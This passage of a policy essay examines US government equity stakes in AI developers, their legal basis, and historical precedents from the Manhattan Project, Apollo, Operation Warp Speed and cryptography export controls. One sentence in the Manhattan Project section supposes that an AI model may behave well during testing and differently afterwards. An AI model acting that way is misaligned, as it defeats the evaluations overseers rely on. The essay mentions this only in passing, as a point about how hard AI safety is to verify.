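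Government purchasing has the same problem. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, asks who gets the contract if the Pentagon owns stock in one supplier and a competitor offers a better price. The Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* quotes his question with approval. In AI, the choice might be between OpenAI, if the government owned shares in it, and a smaller developer in which the government owned none.

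Kalash thinks careful design could contain these conflicts. He would put any shares in a separate public fund, outside the ministries that regulate or buy AI, and cap or suspend the shares' voting rights. Any board seats would go to independent trustees with a purely financial role. He also wants explicit rules that partly government-owned companies get no immunity from antitrust or liability law, no government rescue, and no preference in government contracts.

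Non-voting shares would stop officials from using shareholder votes to influence a model's output, but the government would still lose $4.3 billion in the example above. A separate fund would do more to restrain civil servants, whose agencies would neither hold the shares nor receive the returns, than a president who oversees the regulators and wants credit for the payments to voters. Intel is a warning because the government's shares in it are passive on paper, yet its board materials still mention official help with customers. Kalash's rules on antitrust and contracts would help most, provided Congress wrote them into a law that competitors could enforce in court.

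If the government took a 5 percent stake in every leading developer, as Altman reportedly suggested, it would have much less reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic. But it would then profit from anything that protected the leading companies as a group, such as a limit on their liability or a rule that kept newcomers out.

Some Democrats see ownership as a way to be tougher on the industry. Doug Farrar, a former Federal Trade Commission official, called the existing stakes in the AI supply chain a potential "point of leverage" for a president who wanted to regulate AI, according to Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40*. He may well be right, but Congress and the courts would find it harder to check private pressure from the government as a shareholder than a published rule.

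The president's own investments add another conflict of interest. Trump holds tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, according to financial disclosures cited by CBS News. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently. He could still gain from a federal purchase that raised Nvidia's share price, even if an independent public fund made the purchase.

AI companies could also lose customers abroad if the US government owned part of them. According to Buntz, the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote on LinkedIn that nobody would trust such a company, and compared this to American distrust of the Chinese firm Huawei. He probably overstates the effect of a small, non-voting stake. A few days later, a Commerce Department letter took Fable 5 offline worldwide, which gave foreign customers a more direct reason for concern.

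### Did Congress authorise the stakes?

The Cato Institute, which opposes the deals, counts 41 companies in which the administration has acquired or sought a stake. CBS News described all 41 as holdings in its headline, but when Cato published the breakdown, only 15 deals had closed and four had partly closed. The other 22 had only been announced. Cato's count excludes investments by the International Development Finance Corporation, a federal lender that Congress expressly authorized in 2018 to buy minority stakes. Mint reported 43 deals in October and total spending of around $30 billion. At OpenAI's March valuation, a 5 percent stake in the company would cost more than all of those deals combined.

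Lawfare's analysis, written soon after the Intel deal, found the administration's legal position arguable. The CHIPS Act lets Commerce make "other transactions" on terms it considers appropriate and doesn't forbid taking shares. Title III of the Defense Production Act also has broad language about purchases. A 1945 law restricts agencies from acquiring a corporation "to act as an agency", but it probably doesn't cover a minority stake in a chipmaker.

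Cato Institute's *The Government's Unprecedented Equity Portfolio Has a Distressingly Weak Legal Foundation* replies that when Congress wants the government to own shares, it says so clearly, as it did in the 2008 bank rescue and the 2020 pandemic relief law. It adds that Congress rejected equity authority in the CHIPS Act. That last point is weaker than it sounds, because the failed amendment by Sanders and Senator Elizabeth Warren would have required Commerce to take equity or warrants. Senators could have voted against the requirement and still been willing to let Commerce choose.

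The evidence against the legality of the Pentagon's stakes is stronger. Press (2026), in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes*, concludes that they are probably unlawful. The White House budget office asked Congress to authorise such stakes in the 2026 defence bill, and Congress did not. The White House had little reason to ask if it thought the Pentagon already had clear authority. The president also does not appear to have made the findings that Title III requires. In December 2025, Congress listed the permitted uses of another Pentagon fund and did not include share purchases.

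Courts may take a long time to settle this, because companies that agree to a deal rarely challenge it. An Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, sued the company's directors and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in Delaware in March 2026 (The D&O Diary, *Intel derivative suit tests governance implications of government equity stakes*, 2026). Press suggests that a company that lost a Pentagon contract to a competitor the Pentagon partly owns could also sue, arguing that the buyer had a financial interest in the winner.

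The Senate's version of the 2027 defence bill would give the Pentagon explicit authority until 2037 to buy stakes in suppliers of critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries, but not in AI developers. If OpenAI donated shares, the government would not need money to buy them, but creating a public fund to hold them would probably require an Act of Congress. According to Cato, the White House reached the same conclusion about Trump's plan for a sovereign wealth fund, and then began making deals one at a time.

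## What did the Manhattan Project require, and what followed it?

In the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, the government owned the factories and hired companies to run them. With Intel, the government bought part of the company but left it in charge of its own factories. Supporters of a federal AI project often cite the Manhattan Project as their model, as the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission did in 2024. The official histories show who gave the orders, where the money went and what happened to the technology after the war.

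### From committee to Army command

The government took almost three years to commit to building the bomb. In October 1939 President Roosevelt learned of a letter in which Albert Einstein warned that uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible and that Germany was probably pursuing them. Roosevelt set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST, which houses CAISI). The committee's first expenditure, in February 1940, was $6,000. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), an Energy Department history, university scientists did most of the early research and private foundations paid for most of it.

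Vannevar Bush, who ran the Carnegie Institution, a private research organisation, brought this work under federal control in stages. In June 1940 he persuaded Roosevelt in less than ten minutes to create a National Defense Research Committee. The committee took over the uranium work, and Bush stopped scientists from publishing on the subject. A year later he became head of a larger research office that reported directly to the president. Two expert reviews in 1941 gave no assurance that a bomb could be ready in time for the war. A British report changed his mind that July by estimating that ten kilograms of the right kind of uranium would be enough for a bomb, which could be ready in about two years.

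Roosevelt approved the project in January 1942, six weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. By May the scientists in charge still did not know which of four methods of making the bomb's fuel would work, so they recommended pursuing all four. This was too much construction for a research office, so Bush handed it to the Army Corps of Engineers, which set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August. Its first chief, Colonel James Marshall, delayed buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted at once. On 17 September the Army gave command of the whole project to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, and within two days he moved to buy the site.

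Gosling concludes that no single decision created the project, because each commitment followed from smaller ones before it. That is closer to the gradual growth in control that Cheng and Katzke expect for AI than to the sudden founding that the phrase "Manhattan Project" suggests. However, the small commitments grew into a large one only because of a war.

The fear of a German bomb that drove the project was largely mistaken. German scientists were little closer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning, but the Allies did not learn this until an intelligence mission investigated in 1944. By then the project had its own factories and momentum, and work continued. A government that started an AI project out of fear of China could misjudge its rival in the same way, and might find the project just as hard to stop.

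### Groves's money and materials

Groves answered to a committee with one member each from the Army, the Navy and Bush's office. A small policy group that included the vice president and the secretary of war sat above the committee. Few other people knew enough to object to his decisions, and only a handful of leaders in Congress knew what the money was for. Gosling calls this secrecy "a blessing in disguise" because it let Groves ignore most of the politics that surround a peacetime programme.

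The project's managers never requested its full cost at the outset. According to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, in Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Kenneth Nichols's Interview, Part 3*, they kept enough money to cover existing commitments and the cost of shutting everything down. They periodically sent the president a new estimate of the total, which gave the secretary of war authority to find more money.

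This arrangement protected the project when its cost forecasts proved wrong. In November 1941 a scientific committee estimated that separating enough uranium would cost between $50 million and $100 million. The Oak Ridge plants that separated it, including the town around them, cost about $1.2 billion. In an openly funded programme, the managers would have had to explain that increase to Congress. An AI project today would probably face questions about cost increases every year.

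Groves could not get steel or copper with money alone, because every other war programme also needed them. The Manhattan District (1947) wrote in its own history that the pace of its work depended largely on its priority ratings, which worked much as a DX rating does today. Groves secured a better rating in his first days on the project. When there was too little copper for the magnets at Oak Ridge, the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to use instead.

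The Army also needed land. It acquired 59,000 acres in Tennessee, where about 3,000 people left their homes within weeks. At Hanford, in Washington state, it sought half a million acres, and many owners went to court for a better price. The officer in charge settled with them because he had less time to spare than money.

### Parallel routes to the bomb's fuel

More than 99 percent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction a bomb needs. Uranium-235 can, but it makes up only 0.7 percent. The two are chemically identical and differ in mass by about 1 percent, so a factory has to separate them by mass. The alternative is plutonium, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can separate it from the uranium.

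Groves built plants for both fuels and used more than one method to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235. In gaseous diffusion, pumps push a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, and the lighter atoms get through slightly more easily. In the electromagnetic method, magnets bend a stream of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter ones bend more. A third method, the spinning centrifuge, kept breaking down, and Groves's committee dropped it in November 1942. Centrifuges turned out to be the best technology in the long run and now do nearly all the world's enrichment, but dropping them did little harm because the project was also pursuing other methods.

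To save time, Groves skipped much of the usual testing in small pilot plants. On 1 December 1942 he told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building plutonium facilities, a day before Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction. The haste caused expensive failures. Rust and sediment short-circuited the first magnets at Oak Ridge, and Groves shut them down in December 1943. The gaseous diffusion plant had no barrier that worked reliably.

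By mid-1944, none of the enrichment plants looked able to produce enough uranium-235 alone. Groves added another method, liquid thermal diffusion, and ran the plants in sequence so that each one further enriched the previous one's output. Scientists at the bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, New Mexico, discovered that plutonium would not work in the simple design they had planned, in which a gun fired one piece of fuel into another. They switched to implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze the plutonium from all sides.

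Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives spending by site to the end of 1945, in the dollars of the time.

| Site | Work | Main contractors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, K-25 | Gaseous diffusion | Kellex (design), Union Carbide (operation) | $512 million |
| Oak Ridge, Y-12 | Electromagnetic separation | Stone & Webster (construction), Tennessee Eastman (operation) | $478 million |
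| Rest of Oak Ridge | Headquarters, utilities, pilot reactor, thermal diffusion | Several | $199 million |
| Hanford | Plutonium production | DuPont | $390 million |
| Los Alamos | Bomb design and assembly | University of California | $74 million |
| Elsewhere | Special materials, research, heavy water, overhead | Several | $237 million |

Brookings puts the total cost of the Manhattan Project at $1.89 billion, while Gosling puts it at about $2.2 billion by the end of the war. Oak Ridge and Hanford accounted for more than four-fifths of the spending in the Brookings figures, and Los Alamos for only 4 percent. The project cost less than a third of what the United States spent on tanks.

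About 130,000 people worked on the project at its peak. Many more must have passed through, since workers at Hanford in particular kept quitting. Planners first expected a town of 13,000 at Oak Ridge. By 1945 it had about 75,000 residents, compared with 6,000 at Los Alamos, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*

Aschenbrenner's proposal to move a few hundred AI researchers to a secure site covers only the equivalent of Los Alamos. The equivalents of Oak Ridge and Hanford would be the chip factories, power stations and data centres, most of which private companies already own.

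### Government plants and company staff

The Manhattan Project relied on what officials now call the government-owned, contractor-operated model. The government owned the land, buildings and machines, and whatever they produced. A company or university hired the staff and managed the daily work. The government paid the bills and took most of the financial risk.

The Manhattan District used cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts for construction and industrial work. The government reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a fee that both sides agree on in advance. If a plant with a $3 million fee costs $150 million instead of $100 million, the contractor still earns $3 million. It gains nothing by inflating the costs but has little reason to cut them. These contracts suit work that nobody has done before, since few companies would offer a fixed price for a factory whose design is still changing.

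DuPont took the Hanford job for a fee of one dollar. Critics had called it a "merchant of death" after the First World War, and its managers did not want to be accused of profiteering again. According to a history hosted by OSTI, the Energy Department's technical archive, the company gave up all patent rights from the project and said it would leave the atomic weapons business after the war. In return, the government covered it against any losses or liabilities. Decades later, when people who had lived near Hanford sued its former operators over radiation, the government paid for the companies' defence.

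Even in wartime, the government had to bargain with the people whose knowledge it needed. DuPont insisted on full control of the plutonium work. Groves liked this because it gave him one organisation to hold responsible, but the Chicago scientists who had invented the process complained that their laboratory was becoming a DuPont subsidiary. Scientists and the Army also disagreed over control of Los Alamos, where the Army planned to make the scientists commissioned officers. Two leading physicists, Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, told the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, that research would suffer under a military chain of command. Groves promised to keep the laboratory civilian through 1943, and it was never militarised.

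The national laboratories continued to use government-owned, contractor-operated facilities after the project ended, and the Department of Energy's *The Manhattan Project* notes that the department still owns most of the major sites. In an AI version of this arrangement, the government would own a data centre and the finished weights, while a company such as OpenAI employed the researchers.

The government would find it much harder to get an AI company to accept DuPont's terms. DuPont could give up plutonium because it made its money from other products. OpenAI and Anthropic would be giving up control of their main product, and building models at cost would not earn the profits their investors expect. The government would have to pay far more than a dollar, let the companies keep commercial rights, or find a legal power to compel them.

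### The Atomic Energy Commission's monopoly

Groves kept control of the nuclear programme for 16 months after the war while Congress argued over who should run it next. The May-Johnson bill would have given the military a strong presence on a new commission and punished security violations with up to ten years in prison. Many project scientists had put up with military control during the war but objected to it in peacetime, and went to Washington to fight the bill. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill for civilian control, which President Truman signed as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946.

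The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission, a board of five full-time civilians, which took over the laboratories, factories and bombs on 1 January 1947. *The Manhattan Project* (Fehner and Gosling, 2012) describes the checks on the Commission, which included a committee for military views, another for scientific advice and a joint committee of Congress to oversee nuclear affairs. Private companies could work for the Commission as contractors, but could not own the material that fuels bombs and reactors or the main plants that produce it.

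The Act also made a whole field of knowledge secret. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing their fuel, or using that fuel for power, unless the Commission had released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 a judge used this rule to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author said he had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. An AI version of this rule could make it a crime for a programmer to share a training method she had worked out at home. It would be harder to enforce than the atomic one, because so many people already know how to train models.

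The monopoly kept bomb material under government control and gave the United States a growing arsenal, including the hydrogen bomb in 1952. But it did not preserve the American lead for long. In September 1944, Bush and his deputy, James Conant, had predicted that the lead would last no more than three or four years. The Soviet Union, helped by its spies inside the project, tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test, and Britain tested one in 1952.

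The 1946 Act cut Britain off from most American nuclear information only three years after Churchill and Roosevelt signed the wartime Quebec Agreement, which Aschenbrenner takes as the precedent for his proposed AI partnership among allies. British scientists had helped build the bomb, but their government then had to repeat much of the work. An ally that sent its researchers and money to an American AI project would need more than a president's promise, since Congress could later overrule it.

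At home, the government monopoly held back civilian nuclear power because companies could not own reactors. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private firms build and run reactors under licence, although the government kept ownership of the fuel for another ten years. Insurers would not cover the full damage from a serious accident, so in 1957 Congress limited the industry's liability and promised up to $500 million of public money for each accident. As with DuPont, companies would run the plants while the government carried much of the risk.

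The Commission now had to both promote and regulate nuclear power. Critics said it was too easy on the industry, and in 1974, after 20 years of this dual role, Congress abolished it and gave its regulatory work to a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. This history is a precedent for Kalash's warning about a government that both owns and regulates AI companies.

Chessen and Martell (2025) write in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that nuclear power has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, yet lost the public's trust because people associated it with weapons and feared radiation. They expect a secret military AI project to make the public distrust AI in the same way. The bomb probably did harm the nuclear industry's reputation, but so did the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and reactors that ran far over budget would have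 put off buyers anyway.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

| | The bomb in 1942 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who held the expertise | University physicists, many of them refugees | Employees of a few companies |
| Private market | None | Already large |
| Goal | One kind of weapon | A technology with many uses |
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips, electricity and top researchers |
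| Proof of success | An explosion | No agreed test |

The comparison between the Manhattan Project and AI works fairly well for expertise. In both cases, the people who understood the technology worked outside the government, and officials had to win them over. But the physicists had no product to sell, and many had fled Hitler and wanted to build the bomb before he did. An AI researcher may own valuable stock in her employer and disagree with the government's aims.

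A much bigger difference is that AI already has a private market. The federal nuclear monopoly created in 1946 put nobody out of business, because there was no nuclear industry yet. A federal monopoly on frontier AI would have to take over or shut down products that companies and the public use every day.

The market also changes what federal money could add. Levin and Maas (2020) define a Manhattan-scale AI effort very roughly in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* as one with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects, which would put it beyond the private sector's means. When they wrote, no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year. OpenAI alone now loses more than that in a quarter. Because investors already fund AI development so heavily, the government would find it far harder to multiply the existing effort by ten.

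Chessen and Martell's main objection is that the Manhattan Project aimed at a single weapon, whereas they expect AGI to be a general-purpose technology whose value depends on how widely people use it. They would rather copy the Apollo moon programme, which was public and civilian, and spend the money on education, energy, safety research and useful applications. They are right about today's models, which do most of their good in ordinary offices and laboratories. Aschenbrenner would reply that superintelligence could give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a secret project makes more sense. The nuclear record still gives Chessen and Martell some support, because fission also had civilian uses, which the weapons monopoly delayed.

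Stolen model weights would be easier to use than stolen bomb designs were. Groves spent most of the Manhattan Project's budget on factories for bomb fuel, and an AI project would similarly spend heavily on chips and data centres. But each new bomb needed its own supply of fuel, so the Soviet Union still had to build reactors before it could use the designs its spies obtained. A thief who stole a model's weights would need only enough chips to run it.

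Money can also speed up a project only when people know what to build. Levin and Maas argue that in 1932 no budget would have produced a bomb within a few years, because nobody knew how to divide the problem into parts. By 1942 scientists could assign enrichment, metallurgy and explosives to separate teams. In 2020 Levin and Maas thought that AGI had probably not reached this stage, partly because neither companies nor governments were spending as if it had. Companies, at least, now are. But their spending shows only what investors believe, and a federal project would waste a great deal of money if AGI still needed an idea that nobody has had.

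The analogy between the Manhattan Project and an AI project is weakest on verifying success. On 16 July 1945 the Manhattan Project tested a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert. It exploded with the force of about 21,000 tons of TNT, and nobody present could doubt that it worked. An AI project would have no equally conclusive test, because definitions of AGI vary and a model can pass one test but fail at similar work. A president might therefore declare success too early.

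The safety of an AI system would be even harder to verify. Before the test, Los Alamos scientists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and dismissed the possibility as extremely remote, according to Fehner and Gosling. They understood the physics well enough to calculate the risk. Even so, they misjudged the fallout, which reached several ranch families the Army had missed in its survey. AI researchers have no comparable equations for predicting how a new model will behave in use, and a model that behaves well during a test may behave differently afterwards.

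## How did agencies develop other strategic technologies?

The atomic bomb is an unusual precedent because no company was selling atomic bombs when the government decided to build one. For other technologies that mattered to national security, federal agencies have hired contractors, ordered products that did not yet exist, funded university research, and tried to keep other people's discoveries secret. Apollo, the Covid vaccines, public-key cryptography, and a 1980s attempt at machine intelligence together cover all four methods, and their outcomes were very different.

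### Buying instead of taking over

In July 2024 Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technology, replied to Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government AGI project. He accepted that investment in AI would grow about a hundredfold, that this would be enough to reach AGI, and that AGI would be essential to military competition, but he denied that a government takeover followed from these premises. He argued that the same reasoning would have led people to expect a Manhattan Project for electricity. Tanks, missiles and the factories that make them all depend on electricity, yet private firms developed it and still produce most of it. He made much the same argument about steel, explosives, computing and the internet. Governments buy all of these, but often aren't the largest customer.

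Tabarrok argues that a government can protect a weapon by guarding only the last few steps of its production. A rival with plenty of power stations still can't build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and engineers. The government can therefore leave most of the supply chain open, which is much cheaper than running a whole industry. He considers nuclear weapons an outlier because the government oversees so much of their supply chain.

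Whether AI fits this pattern depends on how much work it takes to put a finished model to military use. If an army has to combine the model with secret data, special software and equipment, it can buy the model as it buys electricity and guard the rest. If the model is dangerous as soon as training ends, the government has a much stronger reason to control the laboratory. In 2024 Tabarrok could support the comparison with electricity using Aschenbrenner's own figures, which showed that GPT-4 alone solved about 2 percent of a set of real software problems, but 14 to 23 percent when another company added software that let it work in steps.

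The comparison has weakened since then. Mythos worried senior officials in April 2026 because of what the model could do before any agency had adapted it. The added software also costs little to write, so a rival that stole the weights could soon replace it. Training is the expensive step, and in this respect it is more like enriching uranium than generating electricity. The government therefore has good reason to guard the weights closely, but less reason to own the company, because it can make security a condition of its contracts.

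Tabarrok's list also leaves out some takeovers. During the First World War, the federal government ran the railways and the telephone network, and the Navy took control of private radio stations. In the Second World War, the government owned most of the new synthetic rubber plants, which companies operated until it sold them in the 1950s. Railways and rubber were as general-purpose as steel. The American record therefore supports the narrower claim that the government usually buys what it needs in peacetime, but in a major war sometimes takes over what it cannot get quickly enough and later returns it to private control.

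### Apollo

In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. Moon rockets had no other buyers, so NASA had to pay for everything. Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* puts the total at $25.8 billion from 1960 to 1973, unadjusted for inflation. About 400,000 people worked on the programme, according to Fox Business' *The Apollo 11 Moon landing cost billions of dollars* (2019), but NASA's own staff never exceeded about 36,000. Companies such as Boeing, North American Aviation and Grumman employed most of the others.

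NASA kept the main design decisions for itself. The most important was how to reach the Moon. NASA considered flying a gigantic rocket straight to the surface and back, or assembling a ship in Earth orbit from several launches. In July 1962 it chose a third plan, in which the main craft would stay in orbit around the Moon while a small lander went down and came back up. This saved a lot of weight, because the heat shield and the fuel for the journey home never had to land. It also meant that two spacecraft had to meet and dock a quarter of a million miles from help. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, opposed the plan. NASA could defend it because its own engineers had done the calculations. It hired Grumman to build the lander that November, after it had chosen the plan.

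The agency also built enough hardware itself to judge its contractors' work. Its rocket centre in Alabama, under Wernher von Braun, built the first stages for the first two Saturn V flights, and Boeing built the later ones. Engineers who had built a stage themselves were hard to mislead about how long a weld should take. In late 1965 Apollo's programme director, General Samuel Phillips, led an inspection of North American and reported that the company was late, over budget and doing poor work. This kind of supervision cost money. The Planetary Society's *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* counts $20.6 billion of Apollo's cost as direct spending. The remaining $5 billion or so went on costs such as government salaries, ground facilities and the tracking network.

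An agency with enough expertise to overrule its contractors will sometimes be wrong to do so. North American proposed a safer mixture of oxygen and nitrogen for the Apollo cabin, but NASA chose pure oxygen. In January 1967, a fire in the oxygen-filled cabin killed three astronauts during a ground test.

NASA redesigned the spacecraft and landed two men on the Moon in July 1969. By then its budget was well below its 1966 peak, when the agency received more than 4 percent of federal spending. The landing gave the government, the programme's only customer, what it wanted. NASA cancelled three of the remaining planned missions and made its last landing in December 1972.

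### An Apollo programme for AI

Chessen and Martell want the government to copy Apollo instead of the Manhattan Project. They estimate that each project cost about 0.4 percent of national output a year, or about $100 billion today. They are therefore proposing a programme that is public and civilian but no smaller.

They think a secret race to AGI would favour China, which is very good at building the data centres and power stations that training requires. It has planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035. They also draw on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that a country's power depends more on how widely it uses a technology than on who invents it. Their programme would include local offices to help small businesses adopt AI, much as the government's agricultural extension service helps farmers. It would also collect data on how human experts solve difficult problems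 and fund research into approaches that companies neglect, in case today's methods stall and China finds the next one first.

Most of these are sensible ideas, but they have little in common with Apollo. NASA had one goal and one deadline, and everyone could see whether it had met them. Chessen and Martell list seven objectives, from energy supply to diplomacy, and no single event would show that the programme had succeeded. The agricultural extension service is a better precedent for most of what they want.

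They also hope that presenting the work as peaceful science would make a militarised race with China less likely. Apollo gives only modest support for this. It was a civilian programme, but Kennedy wanted to beat the Soviet Union, which responded with its own secret lunar programme. The race was fairly safe because a Moon landing threatened nobody. Calling an AGI project civilian would probably not reassure a Chinese government that thought AGI could disable its defences.

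The strongest proposal is to fund neglected research, because companies have little reason to pay for work that might take decades to produce anything. The government has funded such research successfully before. In 2013, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the Pentagon, awarded Moderna, then a young company, up to $24.6 million to develop drugs and vaccines based on messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries instructions for making proteins. When the government urgently needed a COVID-19 vaccine in 2020, Moderna used mRNA to develop one.

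### Operation Warp Speed

The health and defence departments announced Operation Warp Speed in May 2020. The program ordered vaccines from private companies before anyone knew whether they would work. A company normally waits for trial results before it manufactures on a large scale, because the doses are worthless if the vaccine fails. The government took on much of that risk so that companies could manufacture doses during the trials. The trials followed traditional practice, with some phases overlapping, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

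Officials backed six vaccines that used three different technologies, so that a flaw in one technology would not make the whole effort fail. The mRNA vaccines give the body's cells instructions for making a piece of the virus. Viral-vector vaccines deliver similar instructions inside a harmless virus, and protein vaccines contain the piece itself. The auditors' second report, GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), lists a first production order of 100 million doses from each company.

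| Company | Technology | First production order | Position on 27 March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | mRNA | $1.95 billion | Authorised in December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $1.2 billion | Authorised in December 2020 |
| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | Viral vector | $1 billion | Authorised in February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | $1.2 billion | Late-stage results out, no US application |
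| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | Late-stage US trial unfinished |
| Sanofi | Protein | $1.8 billion | Still in a mid-stage trial |

More than half of the $8.75 billion in these orders went to companies that still had no authorised vaccine in the United States by the following spring. Officials had spread the orders across several companies because they could not know in advance which vaccine would work. If they had ordered only from Sanofi, which received the second-largest order, Americans would have had no vaccine by then.

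The contracts divided the risk according to what each company needed. Pfizer took no federal money for development. It agreed to $19.50 a dose, which the government would pay only after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. Moderna needed money earlier, so the government gave it $430 million for trials and other development, then paid for production as the company reached agreed milestones. Moderna's price was $12.25 a dose, plus $3 more per dose if it won authorisation by the end of January 2021, which it did six weeks early. The government then had the option to buy up to 400 million more doses at $16.50 each.

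In return for federal development funding, five companies also let officials into their factories. Pfizer took no development funding and did not let officials in. All six companies had priority ratings under the Defense Production Act, which helped them get scarce materials.

The companies kept ownership of the vaccines, and the government generally received manufacturing and quality records but not the formulas or the know-how. In five of the six contracts, the government negotiated a right to have another manufacturer make the vaccine for federal use if the company chose to stop production or went bankrupt. That right did not apply if a factory had quality problems, the company raised its price on a later contract, or officials wanted more doses. Pentagon officials expected competition between several vaccines to keep prices down.

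By mid-March 2021 the Covid-19 vaccine programme had committed at least $20 billion, and by the end of the month health workers had given almost 148 million doses. The government was skilled at buying vaccines, but distributing them was the weakest part of the programme. Health organisations told GAO that states often did not know how many doses they would receive or when.

An Operation Warp Speed for AI would lack two conditions that made the original work. Officials could tie payment to the FDA's decision on whether a vaccine was good enough, but no comparable body could certify that a company had delivered AGI. Vaccine makers also needed help to build capacity before they had a product, whereas AI companies already do this with investors' money. Advance orders would make more difference where private demand is weak, such as for AI tools that protect hospitals and small utilities from hackers.

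### Public-key cryptography

The government wanted as many vaccines as possible, but the NSA wanted to slow the spread of cryptography, the science of secret messages. The agency already understood cryptography very well, and strong encryption protects the messages of the people it listens to as well as American secrets.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, perhaps by courier. Public-key cryptography removes that step. Each person has a public key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and a private key, the only key that can unlock it. The best-known version works because a computer can multiply two enormous prime numbers almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way for today's computers to recover the primes from the result. Strangers can therefore communicate securely over an open network, which online shopping and banking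 require.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography from Stanford in 1976, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced a practical method a year later. Mathematicians in British intelligence had made the same discoveries several years earlier and kept them secret, but the secrecy achieved little because the academics made them independently.

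The first American response to cryptography research outside government was to discourage publication. In 1977 an NSA employee, who said he was acting privately, warned a professional society that papers on cryptography might violate arms export law. The researchers presented their work anyway. In 1978 the patent office, at the NSA's request, imposed secrecy orders on a Wisconsin professor's encryption device and on a voice scrambler designed by a group of inventors in Seattle. Both cases caused a public outcry, and the government lifted the orders within months. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then helped set up a voluntary system in which researchers could send papers to the agency before publication. Some did, but the NSA had no way to stop the others from publishing.

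Export controls had a greater effect on encryption. For much of the 1990s, companies could easily export mass-market encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. In 1995 a French researcher found one in eight days by trying the possibilities on spare computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the 128-bit keys that American customers could buy were about 3 × 10^26 times harder to search. This gave foreign customers good reason to look for a non-American supplier.

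The controls also failed to keep strong encryption inside the country. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and never charged him. In another case, a federal court ruled in 1996 that a program's source code was speech under the First Amendment. The government lifted most of the export limits in January 2000.

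In April 1993 the Clinton administration introduced its own encryption product, the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with a secret method designed by the NSA. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen in. Companies did not have to use the chip, but officials hoped that government purchases would make it the standard. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed how a user could keep the encryption while defeating the part that let investigators identify the key. Few buyers wanted a phone whose calls the US government could decrypt, foreign buyers least of all, and the administration abandoned the plan within a few years.

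The NSA lost the power to decide who could have strong encryption, but its defeat was only partial. Its controls kept weak encryption in common use for years, and documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described secret efforts to weaken commercial products and standards.

Published AI research and models with published weights resemble cryptography, since anyone with the right training can use them. Zimmermann could not have recalled PGP, but Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off for everyone because it ran the model on machines it controlled. A frontier developer also needs tens of thousands of advanced chips, while a cryptographer needed only a personal computer. The government therefore has many more ways to control frontier AI than it had with cryptography, at least until someone publishes or steals the weights.

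### Leung's predictions

Leung's (2019) doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, examines the American cases of cryptography, aerospace and biotechnology. She calls these strategic general purpose technologies, meaning that they could create vast economic value and substantially affect national security. Her model covers the state, companies and researchers as such a technology matures.

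Early in a strategic technology's development, the interests of the state, companies and researchers mostly align. The state wants access to the best technology, and both the state and companies invest in research and new markets. Once the technology has spread, the state tries to stop companies and researchers from passing it to foreign adversaries. Some companies also face protests over sales to the military. In cryptography, Leung dates this more hostile phase from 1991. In 2019 she placed AI in the preceding phase, a period of commercial growth that began in 2013.

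She predicted that the state would increasingly restrict AI companies, especially through export controls, and rejected the common view that they had become too powerful to regulate. Her prediction has held up well. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and in 2026 it applied export controls to a finished model.

Leung also expected the industry to split between companies that refused on ethical grounds to work with the state and companies that worked with it willingly. This was only half right. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic and OpenAI split only over particular uses of AI, and both were willing to work for the military.

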